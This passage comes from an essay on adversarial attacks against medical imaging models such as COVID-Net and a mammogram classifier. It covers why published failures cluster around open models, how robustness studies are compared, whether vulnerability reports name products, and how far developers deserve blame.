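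The README's list of updates includes no reply to Hirano's team, though it runs to 28 November 2021, almost a year after PLOS ONE published the attack. Wang and colleagues' own paper, published in November 2020, six months after the preprint, doesn't discuss the attack either. They may have replied privately or somewhere less visible, and a rebuttal would be unusual in a list of releases, so their silence in these two places is poor evidence that they disputed the result or ignored it.

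The developers kept replacing their models. The list includes three new ones from 13 May 2020, 12 days after Hirano's team copied the repository, and three more from June. By late 2021 the dataset had grown to 16,490 COVID-19 images from more than 2,800 patients. The published results for the later models cover only ordinary images, so they don't show whether the extra data made the models harder to fool.

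### Why published failures gather around open models

COVID-Net had competitors when it appeared. VentureBeat mentions Alibaba, RadLogics and Lunit, which claimed that their systems recognised COVID-19 in X-rays or CT scans with more than 90 percent accuracy. MIT Technology Review pointed out that several teams had announced X-ray tools but none had made them fully available, so outsiders could hardly judge their accuracy. An outside team like Hirano's could compute a white-box attack on COVID-Net but not on those tools, because COVID-Net's developers had published everything the attack required.

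The models that researchers test differ systematically from the models that exist. Suppose there are 10 open models and 40 closed ones, and an attack would defeat 90% of each group. If researchers can test all the open models but only two of the closed ones, they will publish about nine failures of open models and perhaps two of closed ones. Someone who counts papers will conclude that open models are the problem, while about 34 equally weak closed models never appear in any paper. Researchers may also be less inclined to write up attacks that fail, which would leave some of the sturdier models out of the literature too.

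A hospital choosing between two products could easily be misled if it finds a paper on how to fool the open one and nothing about the closed one. It may buy the closed product even though that product has had no comparable test, while the open product's weakness is known and the hospital can measure it on its own scans. If buyers regularly reason this way, developers will learn that publishing a model damages its reputation, and researchers will have fewer models to study.

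Authors can reduce the problem by explaining why they chose their target and which similar products they couldn't test. Hirano and colleagues do part of this by explaining that public weights made COVID-Net easy to attack and warning that closed systems might be vulnerable too. But they don't mention that the accuracy claims for competing products had not received the same scrutiny.

### What a fair comparison needs

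In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed attack studies, including the one by Hirano's team. Each study used only one collection of chest X-rays, nine tested only one network design, and only two considered strong defences.

The reviewers, from the University of Luxembourg, then ran their own larger test with seven models, three datasets and 18 diseases. Six of the models were DenseNet-121s trained on different X-rays, and the seventh was a ResNet. Several came from TorchXRayVision, the public library that Knolle and colleagues also used, so even this broad comparison was limited to models that researchers could get.

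Their main attack used repeated gradient steps and changed each pixel by at most one grey level. They scored the models in two ways, by whether the top-ranked finding was still correct after the attack and by how well the top three findings matched the correct ones. The results depended on several choices that a smaller study would have made only once:

- **Training data.** The model trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept the correct top finding in 15.4 percent of cases on average. That was about ten times the rate for the model trained on CheXpert, another large collection, even though the two had the same design.
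- **Test images.** On images from PadChest, a third collection, the model trained on PadChest scored 53.59 percent for the top three findings, more than three times the NIH model's score. The model that looked strongest in the first comparison was therefore far behind in this one.
- **Design.** The ResNet resisted better on PadChest images, but the DenseNet resisted better on NIH images.
- **Type of error.** Confusing two diseases that need the same treatment does less harm than confusing unrelated ones. When the researchers steered a model trained on all three collections towards diseases that rarely occur together with the real one, its top-three score was 11.12 percent, compared with 32.12 percent under an ordinary attack.

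A team that tested only the CheXpert model might have described DenseNet-121 as extremely vulnerable, while one that used the PadChest model and images might have described it as fairly robust. Hirano and colleagues were in a similar position with COVID-Net.

Ghamizi and colleagues also conclude that some chest X-ray models are resilient, which is harder to accept. When they allowed larger changes to the pixels, the score for the top finding rose from 3.84 to 8.06 percent. Allowing larger changes can't make a model safer, because an attacker can still make the smaller ones. The attack evidently missed some changes that would have worked, and the researchers suspect that 25 steps were too few. Their scores are therefore best read as upper limits on how well the models would resist a better attack.

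Most earlier studies have been criticised for giving the attacker full access, since an outsider rarely has a particular hospital's model. That criticism hardly applies to COVID-Net, whose weights anyone could download. Hirano's team was also right to compare the attack patterns with random noise, report errors for each class and try a defence. To support the remark about the tailored design, the team would have needed to train the three designs on the same X-rays, attack them by more than one method, and repeat the test on images from another source.

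### Attacking a model of one's own

Researchers can avoid criticising another team's work by building the target themselves. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained a model to detect breast cancer, using a collection of 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. They then trained image generators to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. The alterations changed the model's answer for 251 (69.1 percent) of the 363 test images it had originally classified correctly. Removing cancer succeeded in 42 of 44 cases, and adding it in 209 of 319.

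It is debatable whether the model made a mistake in those cases. If a generator draws a convincing tumour, a model that reports cancer has classified the image correctly. When the researchers labelled each altered image by what it had been altered to show, the model's AUC was 0.94, higher than the 0.82 it achieved on real mammograms. The real failure would be that somebody had replaced a patient's image, which a more accurate model would not prevent. The COVID-Net attack, by contrast, exposed a weakness in the model itself, whose answer changed although the X-ray looked the same.

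Zhou and colleagues state that they tested only one model and that their findings are specific to it. They built the model themselves, so no outside developer was responsible for the result and there were no outside users to warn. A model built by researchers may also be weaker than the products that clinics buy. The researchers wanted an AUC of at least 0.80 for a meaningful test, and their model only just exceeded that.

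Press coverage was less careful. In *Diagnostic AI may be vulnerable to cyberattacks, UPMC study shows*, Jercich explains that the researchers had trained the model themselves but leaves out the warning that the findings apply only to that model. The article says 69.1 percent of all fake images fooled the model, but that figure covers only fakes made from images the model had first classified correctly. It also gives 29 to 71 percent as the radiologists' accuracy in judging whether images were authentic, but that was their accuracy on the fakes alone. With real images included, the five radiologists were right 53 to 82 percent of the time in the same session.

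Because there was no product to name, the headline cast doubt on diagnostic AI in general. By contrast, VentureBeat, Datanami and MIT Technology Review all reported the developers' warning that COVID-Net wasn't ready for production. The developers had put that warning in their abstract in a short, blunt phrase, while Zhou and colleagues didn't mention their limitation until late in the discussion. Authors who want journalists to report a limitation should probably put it in the abstract.

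### Whether to name the product

Hirano and colleagues name COVID-Net throughout the main text but not in the title or abstract, which refer to deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19. This spares the developers some attention but makes a test of two versions of COVID-Net look like a test of the whole field. It also makes the result harder to find for COVID-Net users who search for it by name. Naming the two versions in the abstract would have been fairer to other developers and more useful to those users.

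Amazon also did not name the product when it reported the intrusion through MONAI Label. Reed identified it by connecting Amazon's description with the maintainers' advisory, which had come out two days earlier, and labelled the connection as an inference. The summary in SecurityWeek's *Amazon: China-Linked Hackers' AI Agents Exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) instead attributes the name to Amazon, so a reader could think that Amazon had publicly named the project.

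A warning that names a product, such as "MONAI Label", lets a laboratory manager search the department's computers for it. A warning about an unnamed imaging application is of little help, as was Google's warning about unnamed hospital software. The US catalogue of exploited flaws also names products. Networks Asia reproduced an entry with the supplier, the product and the deadline, and suggested that organisations outside the US government use the deadline to judge how quickly to act.

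Leaving out the software's name can reduce the blame that falls on a small project and, before the vulnerability is public, gives attackers less information. If Amazon had published in September, before the maintainers had a fix or had warned anyone, naming the software would have shown other attackers where to look. By 20 November, attackers could read the public advisory as easily as Reed did, so the omission mostly affected people who didn't follow security news closely enough to make the connection.

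Google also did not name the administration tool whose second login step attackers could bypass. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that criminals had used AI to write the attack and planned to use it against many targets, but a patch was already available when Google reported the attack in May 2026. The tool's developers may have alerted their users, but Google's report was widely read, and naming the tool there would have alerted others who still needed to install the patch.

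When a study finds a weakness in a model, there is usually no patch to wait for before naming the model. Hiding the name in the COVID-Net study would have meant leaving out the dataset, the three classes and the code, since each would have identified the model, and nobody could then have repeated the test. Researchers should name the model and keep any opinion about its developers separate from the measurements.

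### What developers can fairly be blamed for

Developers deserve blame for a problem that they could have avoided with reasonable effort, given what they knew at the time. Wang and colleagues don't deserve blame for the main weakness in COVID-Net, because they could have avoided it only by not using a neural network. Nobody knew how to build an accurate X-ray network that would resist every computed pattern.

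The developers can fairly be criticised for overstating what their check of a few X-rays had established and for not mentioning deliberate attacks. These are small faults in a research project that told people not to use its models for diagnosis. A company that advertises more than 90 percent accuracy and gives outsiders no way to check it deserves harsher criticism, even if no attack on its product has ever been published.

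Unsafe defaults are easier to judge because developers choose them. MONAI Label's maintainers shipped it with the login off, and the warning in their README only partly excuses that. Reed calls the missing check on file names a basic failure, and programmers have long known how to prevent it. The university shares the blame if it let outsiders reach the server and ran it from the administrator account. Reed notes that no source identifies who was responsible for the server.

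Accusing developers of neglecting a report requires evidence that they received it. Hirano and colleagues don't mention contacting COVID-Net's developers, so the lack of a public reply doesn't show neglect. MONAI Label's maintainers clearly knew of the flaw in their software when they merged the fix, so it is fair to ask why users heard nothing for another month. That delay is easier to excuse if they had few people to do the work, but the public record doesn't show how many they had.

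People who use a model against its developers' advice are responsible for that choice. If a hospital had relied on COVID-Net to diagnose patients despite the advice in the README, the phrase "facile applications" would have described the hospital's conduct much better than the developers'.
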